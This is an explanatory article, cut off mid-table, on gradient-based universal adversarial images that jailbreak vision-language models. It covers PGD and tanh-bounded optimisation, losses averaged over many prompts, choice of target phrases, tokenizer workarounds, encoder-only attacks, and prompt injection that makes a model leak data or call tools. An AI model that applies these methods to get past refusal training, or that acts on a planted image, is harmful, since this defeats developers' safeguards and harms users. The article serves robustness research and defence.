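# Universal gradient-based attacks on multimodal models, and defence against attackers who have full access to the model

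## Multimodal models, adversarial inputs and levels of attacker access

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, extract figures from charts and scanned documents, and increasingly to operate software through screenshots. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input, found by optimisation, that makes the model misbehave. In an image, it is often a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Some perturbations are universal, meaning that a single image spoils the model's answers to many different requests. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can compute such an image directly. Researchers have spent more than a decade looking for reliable defences against adversarial perturbations.

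### From pixels to words

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 150,528 in all. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255.

In a typical VLM, these numbers pass through a vision encoder, a projector and a large language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Vo's *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the most common kind of encoder, which cuts the image into square patches of, for instance, 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Further layers then mix information between the patches, so that the vector for a patch of fur also carries something about the animal around it. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens, and our 224-pixel picture would yield 196 of them.

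LLaVA, an early open VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, is simple enough to write down. Its encoder g comes from CLIP, an older network that learned to match pictures with captions. The encoder turns an image v into features z, and a single matrix W converts those features into vectors h of the same length as the ones the language model uses for words:

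z = g(v),  h = W z

From there on the language model handles the picture and the question in the same way, as one long sequence of vectors. It writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer a = (a₁, a₂, …, a_L) to a question q about the image is therefore a product:

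p(a | v, q) = p(a₁ | v, q) × p(a₂ | v, q, a₁) × … × p(a_L | v, q, a₁, …, a_{L−1})

The image v appears in every factor, so a change to the pixels can shift the probability of every word in the answer.

Newer models mostly keep this layout. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, replace the single matrix with a small two-layer network that merges each 2-by-2 block of features into one token. They also feed features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, give four of their five models a vision encoder, but the 12-billion-parameter model instead uses a single matrix of 35 million parameters to map patches of raw pixels straight into the language model. According to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), that model and Inkling, from Thinking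 Machines Lab, are the first large open-weight models to take in text, sound and images this way. With or without an encoder, every step from pixel to token probability is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can still compute gradients.

An attacker can measure how changes to an image affect some quantity, such as the probability that the answer begins with a given word. The gradient of that quantity with respect to the pixels is a list of slopes, one for each of the 150,528 values. Each slope gives how fast the quantity rises or falls when that value alone increases by a tiny amount. Developers train models by using gradients to adjust the weights while the data stay fixed, whereas an attacker adjusts the pixels and leaves the weights unchanged. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes, and projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack algorithm, repeatedly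 changes the pixels in small steps that follow the slopes.

### Refusal training and jailbreaks

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Developers then train it further. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) name instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the two dominant methods at the time. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples that pair an instruction with the output the developer wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, trained on people's preferences between answers, scores the first model's outputs, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that score highly. Refusal training is the part of this further training in which the desired output is a refusal. The Gemma Team list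 the kinds of content that their training aims to prevent, including child sexual abuse material, instructions for real-world harm, hate speech and harassment.

After a harmful request, a well-trained model gives high probability to the opening words of a refusal and low probability to the opening words of a compliant answer. A jailbreak is an input that raises the probability of the compliant opening far enough that the model answers a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early chatbot jailbreaks by hand, using role-play and similar tricks that Qi and colleagues compare to social engineering. An optimised image can jailbreak a model without these tricks.

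### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input that carries an adversarial perturbation. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda. A network that names animals labels the photograph correctly but mislabels a second one that a person cannot tell apart from the first.

Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes at making a classifier fail. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change matters far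 more than its size, and an attacker can use the gradient to find an effective direction.

Size still needs a measure. Write δ for the perturbation, with one entry δᵢ per pixel value. Two measures, or norms, turn up constantly:

- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), is ordinary distance. It adds up the change over the whole image.
- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|, looks only at the value that changed most.

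Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an input, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. Most later work instead fixes a maximum perturbation size ε, usually in the ℓ∞ norm, and examines how badly the model can go wrong within that limit.

With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, while a red value of 252 can fall to 244 but rise only to 255, the highest valid value. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all 150,528 values by 8 steps at once. That perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 12.2 when pixels are rescaled to 0–1, so an ε means very little without its norm.

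The budget is a rough proxy for what a person would not notice, since a change that is invisible in foliage can show as grain on a clear sky. Some attackers set no budget. Qi and colleagues ran attacks with ε = 16/255, starting from a panda photograph, and attacks with no limit, starting from random noise.

Qi and colleagues also quantified why images are easier to attack than text. In MiniGPT-4, one of the VLMs they attacked, a 224-by-224 image takes up 32 tokens. There are about 10^362,507 such images, compared with about 10^128 texts of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary. Even if each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, which allows 17 levels per value, there are still around 10^185,000 images to choose from. Images are also easier to search because pixel levels lie close together, so a small step along the gradient nearly always lands near a legal image, while no word lies a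 small step away from "cat". The text attack that Qi and colleagues ran for comparison took roughly 12 times as much computation as the image attack.

### What the attacker can reach

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and weights, can read the model's internal states and can compute any gradient. The other two levels are black-box, meaning that the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. At the first of these, each reply comes with scores, such as the probability of every possible token. The attacker can then change an image slightly, send it in and check whether the probability of the wanted answer went up, which gives a slow and noisy estimate of the gradient. At the second, the attacker sees only the text of the reply and learns little more than whether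 the model complied. Black-box attackers can also optimise an image on an open model, called a surrogate, and hope that it works on the closed one.

An attacker's access can also fall between white-box and black-box. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, use the term grey-box for an attacker who has some components of the system but not the rest. This can happen with VLMs because their makers reuse published encoders. Liu and colleagues left CLIP's weights unchanged when they trained LLaVA, so anyone with a copy of CLIP also has LLaVA's encoder. Qwen3-VL's encoder also began as a public one, SigLIP-2, although the Qwen Team trained it further. Jain and colleagues tabulate experiments from 65 peer-reviewed works, of which 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, while 9 mix several levels. Of the 65 works, 58 involve images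 or video.

### Who is attacking whom

The same mathematics applies to two different situations. In the first, a jailbreak in the usual sense, the user is the attacker and supplies the adversarial image together with a request for something the developer has trained the model to withhold.

In the second, the user is the victim. A third party plants an image on a web page or in an email, and when the user's model processes the image, the model acts for the third party. Nasr and colleagues call this prompt injection, and the harms they list include leaked private data, deleted files and unauthorised emails. Jain and colleagues describe a 2023 attack of this kind by Fu and colleagues, in which an altered image made a model call tools, such as a calendar manager, without the user requesting it.

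A user who jailbreaks a model on their own computer doesn't need to hide the image from anyone, so the perturbation budget hardly matters. An image planted for a victim may have to look like an ordinary picture. Universality is also nearly a requirement for a planted image, because the attacker cannot know what the victim will type. The jailbreaking user could compute a new image for each request, so a universal image is mainly a convenience.

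For both situations, researchers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge can be a person, a program or another model.

### From classifiers to chatbots

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples in 2013 and found that many images that fooled one network also fooled others, even networks trained on different data. Biggio and colleagues published on the same weakness that year. Jain and colleagues credit 2014 work by Goodfellow and colleagues for the standard formulation, in which the attacker maximises the model's error within a limit on the perturbation. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) then showed that adding one faint pattern to almost any photograph would change a classifier's label with high probability. Defences appeared at the leading conferences throughout these years, but Nasr and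 colleagues recall that variants of known, simple attacks regularly broke them. This work concerned classifiers, where the worst outcome is a wrong label. In 2023 researchers applied the same methods to models that generate text. Qi and colleagues found that a single image could jailbreak a VLM across many harmful requests, and showed the effect on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. Shortly afterwards Carlini and colleagues published adversarial attacks on aligned models, and Zou and colleagues published similar attacks using strings of text. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, also in 2023, hid instructions in images and sounds.

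### Why assume full access

Many attackers have full access to the model. The Gemma Team released Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta made the weights of Muse Spark Open, a multimodal model with 816 billion parameters, public on 15 October 2026 (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Anyone with enough hardware can compute gradients through such a model (or retrain it until it stops refusing, which is a separate problem). Attackers don't have to go through a company's server, which could limit their queries or close their accounts, so any protection has to be in the weights, where attackers can study it for as long as they like.

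The other reason, which also applies to closed models, is that full access gives a worst case. Cryptographers have assumed since Auguste Kerckhoffs in the 1880s that the enemy knows the system. Nasr and colleagues want the same assumption here, and want attackers to be allowed generous computing power. In their view, a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours does not offer the kind of security that cryptography does. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that truly withstands the first also withstands the second. However, a successful white-box attack does not establish that anyone could attack a product whose weights are secret.

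Access to the weights does not guarantee a strong attack either. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods unreliable on text and report that skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. But they say that algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, broke defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any human could.

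## How gradients turn an image into an attack

In the simplest case, the attacker starts with one image, one request and a chosen answer, then adjusts the image's pixels until the model gives that answer a high probability. To make a universal image, the attacker runs the same steps over many requests.

### The attack loss

The attacker needs a single number to push down. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole answer:

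J(v) = −log p(a₁ | v, q) − log p(a₂ | v, q, a₁) − … − log p(a_L | v, q, a₁, …, a_{L−1})

Suppose the answer has five tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 1%. The loss is then 23.0, and the chance of the model producing the whole answer is one in ten billion. If changes to the image raise each probability to 90%, the loss falls to 0.53 and the chance rises to 59%.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) compute each term as if the model had already written the earlier target tokens correctly. This practice, called teacher forcing, yields all the terms in one pass through the model. Ideally, they explain, an attacker would let the model write a long reply, score it for harm and trace the score back to the pixels, but that takes a separate pass for every token. Attackers therefore usually target only the first few words.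 Carlini and colleagues found that a model whose reply begins harmfully tends to carry on that way without further help.

The wording of the target strongly affects how often the attack works. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) first used a bare word of agreement as the target, and their images worked on 14% to 19% of test requests, depending on the variant of the attack. When the target also restated the request, the figure rose to 70% or 71%. A model can produce a word of agreement and still refuse in the next clause, which may be why the shorter target did worse. Adding a second term to the loss to make refusals less likely did not help.

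### From the answer back to the pixels

The gradient calculation runs through the model in reverse. For LLaVA, with its encoder g and its projector matrix W, the result is

∇ᵥJ = G(v)ᵀ Wᵀ ∇ₕJ

Backpropagating through the language model gives ∇ₕJ, the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the visual tokens. Multiplying by the transpose of W converts these into slopes with respect to the encoder's features. G(v) holds the slope of every feature with respect to every pixel value, so the last multiplication gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The software works layer by layer and never computes G(v) in full.

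Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the PGD update for an attacker who wants to increase a classifier's error. An attacker who wants a particular answer reverses the sign:

v^(t+1) = Π[ v^(t) − α · sign(∇ᵥJ(v^(t))) ]

Every pixel value moves by the same step α, up or down according to the sign of its slope. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest limit. For example, if a red value was 120 in the original image and the budget is 8, it can rise no higher than 128. If it has reached 127 and a step of 2 would take it to 129, the projection sets it to 128. It can still come down later if its slope changes sign.

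Discarding the size of the slopes doesn't waste any of the ℓ∞ budget, because the budget limits each value separately. Moving a value with a tiny slope doesn't reduce how far a steeper one can move. The older fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), moves each value by the full amount allowed in one step. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

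Gradient methods can get stuck in a poor solution. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together with no outliers. They tested classifiers for handwritten digits and very small photographs, so the result is only a hint about VLMs. Carlini and colleagues tested VLMs directly. They started from random noise, set no real limit on the change and ran PGD for at most 500 steps. Every model they tried produced a chosen toxic phrase in every case. The average change had an ℓ2 length of 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the others. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are all well below 12.2, the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8/255.

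### Bounding the change with tanh

Many people prefer Adam, an optimiser that sets each step partly from a running average of earlier gradients. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that projection interferes with such methods, because clipping changes the pixels in a way that the running average does not reflect. If the clipping is done inside the loss function instead, the loss has zero slope with respect to any value past the limit, so the optimiser gets no signal to bring that value back.

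Their solution was to optimise a different variable, one that can take any value and still always gives a legal image. Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, use a version of it that also limits the size of the change:

v = v₀ + ε · tanh(u)

Here v₀ is the original image, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the optimiser can move u freely without changing any pixel value by more than ε. The slope for u is the slope for the pixel times ε(1 − tanh²(u)). That factor is ε when u is 0 and falls to 0.07ε when u is 2, so pixel values near the limit move slowly but do not get stuck.

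I doubt that the choice between projection and tanh matters much, going by Carlini and Wagner's own comparison.

 

With their better objective functions, Carlini and Wagner got similar results from each method of keeping pixel values in the valid range. Plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam found equally good solutions, though Adam was much faster. The choice of objective mattered more, altering the size of the change to the image by up to a factor of three. Cross-entropy, the kind of loss J is, performed worst. Carlini and Wagner were minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the objective, and the slope of cross-entropy varied so much during the search that no single weight suited it. That ranking probably doesn't carry over to VLM attacks, because an attack with a fixed budget for the size of the change doesn't need a weight.

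Rahmatullaev and colleagues run AdamW, a variant of Adam, for up to several hundred steps with ε between 0.1 and 0.5. If their pixel values run from −1 to 1, as their clipping step suggests, this ε is equivalent to a change of 13 to 64 of the 255 levels. They list the attack as imperceptible, which is hard to accept at the upper end of that range.

### Why so many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues use a model that is just a weighted sum to explain why small perturbations can have large effects. Let the score be s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ, with one weight for each of the 150,528 pixel values of a 224-by-224 image, and suppose every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Changing one pixel value by ε = 8/255, or 0.0314, moves the score by only about 0.00003.

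If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one, all the contributions have the same sign, and the score rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314, or about 4.7. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel. The size of their sum typically grows with the square root of their number, about 388, so the score moves by about 388 × 0.001 × 0.0314, or 0.012. Both perturbations change every pixel value by exactly 8 levels, so they have the same ℓ2 length.

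Suppose the score is the natural logarithm of the odds that the model complies, and those odds start at 1 to 99. Raising the score by 4.7 multiplies the odds by about 110, which takes the probability of compliance from 1% to roughly 53%. Raising it by 0.012 leaves the probability at about 1%.

The gap depends on the number of pixel values:

| Pixel values | Aligned change in score | Typical random change | Ratio |
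|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 1 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 grey image) | 0.025 | 0.0009 | 28 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224, colour) | 4.7 | 0.012 | 388 |
| 602,112 (448 × 448, colour) | 18.9 | 0.024 | 776 |

The score changes in the table apply only if the weights stay the same size as the image grows, which may not be true in a trained network. But the ratio is the square root of the number of pixel values whatever size the weights are, as long as all the weights for an image are the same size.

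A VLM is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that modern networks behave almost linearly over short distances because their designers choose components that make training easy. Their evidence is the success of their one-step attack, which would be exact for a linear model. This account is incomplete, because Mądry and colleagues found that successful perturbations aligned less with the original gradient as they grew larger, and some pointed against it. This is a good reason to recompute the gradient at every step.

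### Why text is harder to attack

A language model also turns each text token into a vector, and an attacker can compute the gradient for that vector. The attacker then has to convert the adjusted vector back into a real token, which is difficult because words have no close neighbours. Nasr and colleagues attribute the brittleness of gradient attacks on text to this conversion.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the text attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses the gradient only to propose replacements. It then runs the model on many candidate texts and keeps the best one. The version that Rando and colleagues ran tested 512 candidates at each step, whereas a step of the image attack needs one forward and one backward pass.

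Qi and colleagues compared image attacks with text attacks, using an earlier method for the text. They gave the text attack as many tokens as an image takes up, and the same loss, target sentences and 5,000 iterations. The text could be gibberish. The text attack used twelve times as much computation but ended with a higher loss than any of the image attacks, including the one limited to 16/255.

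The results were more mixed for the model's behaviour than for the loss. On requests for disinformation, the text attack succeeded 69% of the time and the 16/255 image 59%. On requests about violence and crime, the image raised the rate of harmful answers from 50% to 80%, while the text attack lowered it to 24%. Qi and colleagues caution that no theorem proves images are easier to attack, and that better methods for searching over text might narrow the gap.

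Carlini and colleagues found evidence that text attacks were failing because their search methods were weak. They built puzzles in which the attacker had to find a text that made GPT-2, a small language model, produce a particular rare output. Brute force had already solved every puzzle. One leading text attack, ARCA, solved 11.1% of them, and another, GBDA, solved 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The failure of these attacks against a chatbot was therefore little evidence that the chatbot was robust. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that stronger text attacks would succeed.

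Text attacks have since become much stronger. In Rando and colleagues' tests on the open model Chameleon, GCG worked on 64% of requests and optimised images on 71%, against 2.5% with no attack. They estimate that GCG needed a little under three times as much computation as the images did. The ratio was 12 in Qi and colleagues' work, and it has fallen as their caveat would suggest, but the fall is only a rough measure of progress because the two studies used different models and methods.

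Text attacks improved again in 2026. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient in GCG with a predicted one, which gives 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per unit of time. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent starts from more than 30 published attacks and designs new ones that reach a lower loss. Image attacks still have the advantage of a smooth search space, but these results suggest that the difficulty of attacking text is not a fixed property of language models.

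### Rounding to 8 bits

During optimisation a pixel can have a value such as 120.37. An ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so saving the image rounds every value and slightly alters the perturbation. This hardly matters for large perturbations, but it can undo an attack that uses very small ones. Carlini and Wagner could give a photograph any label they liked by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value. To make their attacks survive rounding, they rounded the finished image and, where necessary, repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

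In the linear example, rounding would barely weaken the attack. Rounding errors are effectively random, with a typical size of 0.29 levels, and would shift the score by about 0.0004, while the attacker gained 4.7. Yet Rahmatullaev and colleagues found that saving and reloading an image could break their attack, even with a generous budget. Presumably their optimiser had found a solution that depended on fine, non-linear detail in the model.

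Their remedy is to add fresh random noise to the image at every step:

v = clip(v₀ + ε · tanh(u) + ξ),  ξ ~ N(0, σ²I)

The formula in the paper adds v₀ a second time, apparently by mistake. At each step, σ equals the standard deviation of the difference between the current image and its rounded copy. An image that works only with exact pixel values now gets a high loss on most steps, so the optimiser moves towards images that still work when their pixels change slightly.

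### Image tokenisers that block the gradient

Some models turn images into discrete tokens, much like words. Chameleon's tokeniser first computes 1,024 vectors for an image, then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the gradient is zero. The gradient also doesn't predict the occasional abrupt switch to another entry, so it isn't useful even to an attacker with full access to the weights.

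Rando and colleagues got round this by training a small two-layer network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, to approximate the codebook lookup with a smooth function. One version, the embedding shortcut, outputs the vectors that the language model would normally receive. The other, the 1-hot shortcut, outputs a probability for each possible token and passes on a blend of the token vectors weighted by those probabilities. With the shortcut in place, the attacks worked on 70.0% of requests for the embedding version and 71.3% for the 1-hot version.

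When Rando and colleagues switched the shortcut off and sent the same images through the real tokeniser, the success rate fell to 0% for the embedding version and 47.5% for the 1-hot version. Images from the embedding shortcut worked only on a modified copy of the model. The paper's headline figure, 72.5% for a single universal image, comes from that shortcut, so it presumably applies only to such a copy. The 1-hot version depended on a temperature setting that spreads probability over more tokens. At the ordinary setting of 1, its success rate through the real tokeniser was 0%.

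In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) avoid the mismatch with a straight-through estimator, which keeps the real lookup in the forward pass but computes gradients as if the lookup had left the vectors unchanged. With a budget of 4/255, their attack cut a multimodal model's average accuracy on three sets of questions about images from 66.9% to 6.4%. Because the forward pass used the real tokeniser, the result applies to the model as people would run it.

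An attacker can also target the vectors before the lookup, which requires no access to the language model. The attacker picks a second image and alters the first until its vectors resemble those of the second. In the reported examples, the model then captions the altered image as though it were the second one. Changing the tokens is not enough for an attack to succeed, since even failed attacks on one family of models changed about 125 of the 128 tokens.

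*Q-MLLM* (2025) presents the same kind of lookup as a defence because it blocks the gradient, but both of these workarounds restore a usable gradient.

### Memory and time

The language model is usually by far the largest part of a VLM, and computing gradients through it takes a lot of memory. According to *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), this memory requirement is one reason later work moved from attacking the whole model to attacking only the vision encoder.

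Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, measured the saving. In the four VLMs they attacked, the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. Their loss ignores the model's answer and compares only encoder outputs:

J(v) = ‖g(v) − g(v_target)‖² / d

where v_target is an image whose description the attacker wants the model to give and d is the number of values in the encoder's output. On a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, attacking the encoder alone used 13–16% of the memory, compared with 44–47% for the whole model. On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds, while the full attack ran for more than 20 minutes without success. That failure should not count for much, since Rahmatullaev and colleagues optimised images through the whole of a related model, Qwen2-VL, in at most several hundred steps.

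Attacking only the image encoder takes less compute, but it also gives the attacker less control. Zini and colleagues made every model describe an image wrongly at least 93% of the time. When they tried to make the model describe a particular, randomly chosen image instead, success ranged from about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to 47% on Granite-Vision. Neither test involved a jailbreak. An encoder-only loss contains no term for the text of the answer, so an attacker who wants a harmful reply must first find a target image that would produce one.

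Another way to save time is to start the attack from a better perturbation. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, train a network on many pairs of images to produce perturbations directly. For a new pair, the network produces a perturbation in a few forward passes, without computing gradients through the encoders under attack. Ordinary gradient attacks that start from this perturbation need fewer steps and succeed more often.

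## How one perturbation is made to work on many prompts

An image optimised for one request often fails on another. To make a universal image, the attacker looks for a single set of pixel changes that lowers the average loss over many requests. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers.

### Universal perturbations for classifiers

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues keep the perturbation fixed and vary the photograph. Write k(v) for the label that a classifier gives to an image v. A perturbation δ is universal if it is small and changes the label of most natural images:

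‖δ‖ ≤ ε  and  P[ k(v + δ) ≠ k(v) ] ≥ r

where r is the success rate the attacker wants. The algorithm starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If δ already changes the label of an image, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would push this image across the boundary to another label, adds that change to δ, and projects the result back into the budget. It makes further passes through the set until δ fools the required share of images.

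The perturbations were computed from 10,000 training images and could change each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new images, depending on the classifier. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 labels, still changed the label that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to more than 30% of new images.

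Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this to directions that many images share. They computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many images and found that these perturbations lay mostly in a space of far fewer dimensions than the images themselves. Among perturbations of the same length, a random vector from the 100 leading dimensions changed the label of nearly 38% of new images, a random vector from the whole image space changed 10%, and the perturbation from their algorithm changed 85%. The attacker's choice among the shared directions therefore matters too.

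In an attack on a VLM, the attacker supplies the whole image, which stays fixed while the accompanying text varies.

### The loss averaged over prompts

Let J(v; q, a) be the loss from the previous section, for an image v, a prompt q and a target answer a. With N training prompts, the universal attack on a VLM is

minimise over δ:  (1/N) · [ J(v₀ + δ; q₁, a₁) + … + J(v₀ + δ; q_N, a_N) ],  with every |δⱼ| ≤ ε

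Computing all N gradients at every step takes a lot of compute, so attackers usually sample prompts instead. Rahmatullaev and colleagues draw one question at random per step, and *VisInject* (2026) does the same with a pool of 60 questions. The gradient for a randomly drawn prompt equals the average gradient in expectation, so over many steps the image changes roughly as it would if the attacker used every prompt at each step.

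A shared perturbation can raise the score less on some prompts than a perturbation made for each prompt alone. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, each of which can change by up to 1 in either direction, and the attacker wants to raise a score on three prompts. The gradients of the score are (3, 1), (1, −2) and (2, 0.5). They add up to (6, −0.5), so the best shared perturbation raises the first value and lowers the second, although the first and third prompts would each gain more if both values were raised.

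| Prompt | Gradient | Gain from the shared (+1, −1) | Gain from its own best perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (1, −2) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | (2, 0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | (6, −0.5) | 6.5 | 9.5 |

The difference of 3 comes from using one perturbation for all the prompts. Prompt 2 adds nothing to it, because the shared perturbation is also the best one for that prompt alone. Prompts 1 and 3 account for the difference, because the attack would work better on them if the second pixel value rose.

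The same example shows that sampling one prompt at a time can produce a worse perturbation. PGD uses only the sign of each slope, and two of the three prompts have a positive slope for the second value, so single-prompt steps would raise it more often than they lowered it. The perturbation would drift to (+1, +1), which gains 4 and 2.5 for prompts 1 and 3 but loses 1 for prompt 2, for a total of only 5.5. Averaging the gradients over a batch before taking the sign makes this less likely, and so does Adam's running average.

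Success on the training prompts is weak evidence that an image is universal. In the weighted-sum model from the previous section, ten prompts might have weights with unrelated signs. At any pixel value, one sign will usually be more common just by chance, and a perturbation that follows the more common sign at each pixel value gives each prompt about a quarter of the gain it could get from its own perturbation. An eleventh prompt with unrelated signs would gain nothing on average. If an image also works on prompts that were not used in the optimisation, the prompts must have something in common that the image exploits.

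A universal image can score worse than images made for individual prompts and still succeed as often, because it only has to push the model far enough to comply. Rando and colleagues compared universal and separate images on the same 80 test requests. With their 1-hot shortcut, separate images succeeded 71.3% of the time and the best universal image 53.8%. With the embedding shortcut, whose images failed on the unmodified model, one universal image did at least as well as the separate ones.

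### The choice of target answer

Qi and colleagues leave the prompt out of the loss altogether. Their training set consists of 66 derogatory sentences about one gender, one race and humanity in general. They look for an image that makes the model likely to write these sentences when it receives no text:

minimise over v:  −log p(y₁ | v) − log p(y₂ | v) − … − log p(y₆₆ | v)

Each PGD step uses a batch of eight sentences. The attacker then puts the finished image before a request. One such image made MiniGPT-4 much more likely to give instructions for a murder, although the attack had never optimised for such instructions.

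This loss doesn't tie the image to a particular question, but it also doesn't reward the model for answering the question it is asked. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) found this problem when they reproduced the attack on MiniGPT-4 in *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*. When asked to write a computer virus, the model produced a rant about humans as carriers of a virus.

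Rahmatullaev and colleagues chose nearly the opposite design. They list a training set of 100 harmless and 50 harmful questions, none of them about the image, and give every question the same short phrase of agreement as its target. The loss covers only that phrase, not what the model writes next. Wang, Ji and colleagues tested a related image, trained to make the model agree and restate the request. When they asked for a message encouraging self-harm, the model agreed but wrote a message of support instead.

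They also compared the two designs on unseen requests. On 100 requests that mostly asked for dangerous or illegal help, the image trained on harmful sentences worked 64% of the time and the one trained on agreement 83%, against 37% with no attack. On Qi and colleagues' own test requests, the image trained on harmful sentences did better in all four categories. For requests about harm to humanity as a whole, the image trained on agreement did worse (6.7%) than no attack (33.3%). Most requests in that category are phrased as questions, while the training requests were instructions, and Wang, Ji and colleagues attribute the weak results of their own attack there to this mismatch. An image that works on many prompts can therefore still depend on the form of its training material.

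Varying the target phrase makes the attack less dependent on any one phrase. In a second version of their attack, Rahmatullaev and colleagues drew the target opening at random from a fixed list of affirmative phrases at each step, without matching it to the question. Success rose from 20.5% to 93.4% on Phi-3.5-Vision, and by between 17 and 44 percentage points on the other three models. They explain the improvement by arguing that a single target lets the image overfit to that phrase.

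Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, go further and stop demanding exact words. At each position t in the answer, they take the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary and average them, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. They then compare this average, μₜ, with a blend eₜ of the vectors for the current and later target tokens:

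J_sem = (1/T) · Σₜ [ 1 − cos(μₜ, eₜ) ]

A near-synonym of the target has a similar vector, so predicting it lowers this loss almost as much as predicting the target, but doesn't lower the usual loss. The blend weights later tokens by how similar they are to the model's current prediction. Fixed weights could make training unstable and lead to answers that didn't refuse the request but had little to do with it. Cui and colleagues mainly wanted images that also work on other models, but their argument about overfitting to exact tokens agrees with what Rahmatullaev and colleagues found when they varied the openings.

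### Optimising an image and a text suffix together

A user who is trying to jailbreak a model controls the text as well as the image. Wang, Ji and colleagues exploit this in two stages. The first is Qi and colleagues' attack, with the same 66 sentences and no text. In the second, they append a suffix s of 20 tokens to each of 66 harmful requests and optimise the image and the suffix together, so that the model agrees and restates the request:

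minimise over v and s:  −log p(a₁ | v, q₁ ‖ s) − … − log p(a₆₆ | v, q₆₆ ‖ s)

The symbol ‖ means the suffix follows the request. One backward pass gives the gradients for the pixels and the suffix tokens. PGD then updates the image, and GCG updates the suffix.

Because the team also tested versions with a part missing, it is possible to see what each part adds. These are the success rates on 100 unseen requests:

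| Training | Image only | Image and suffix |
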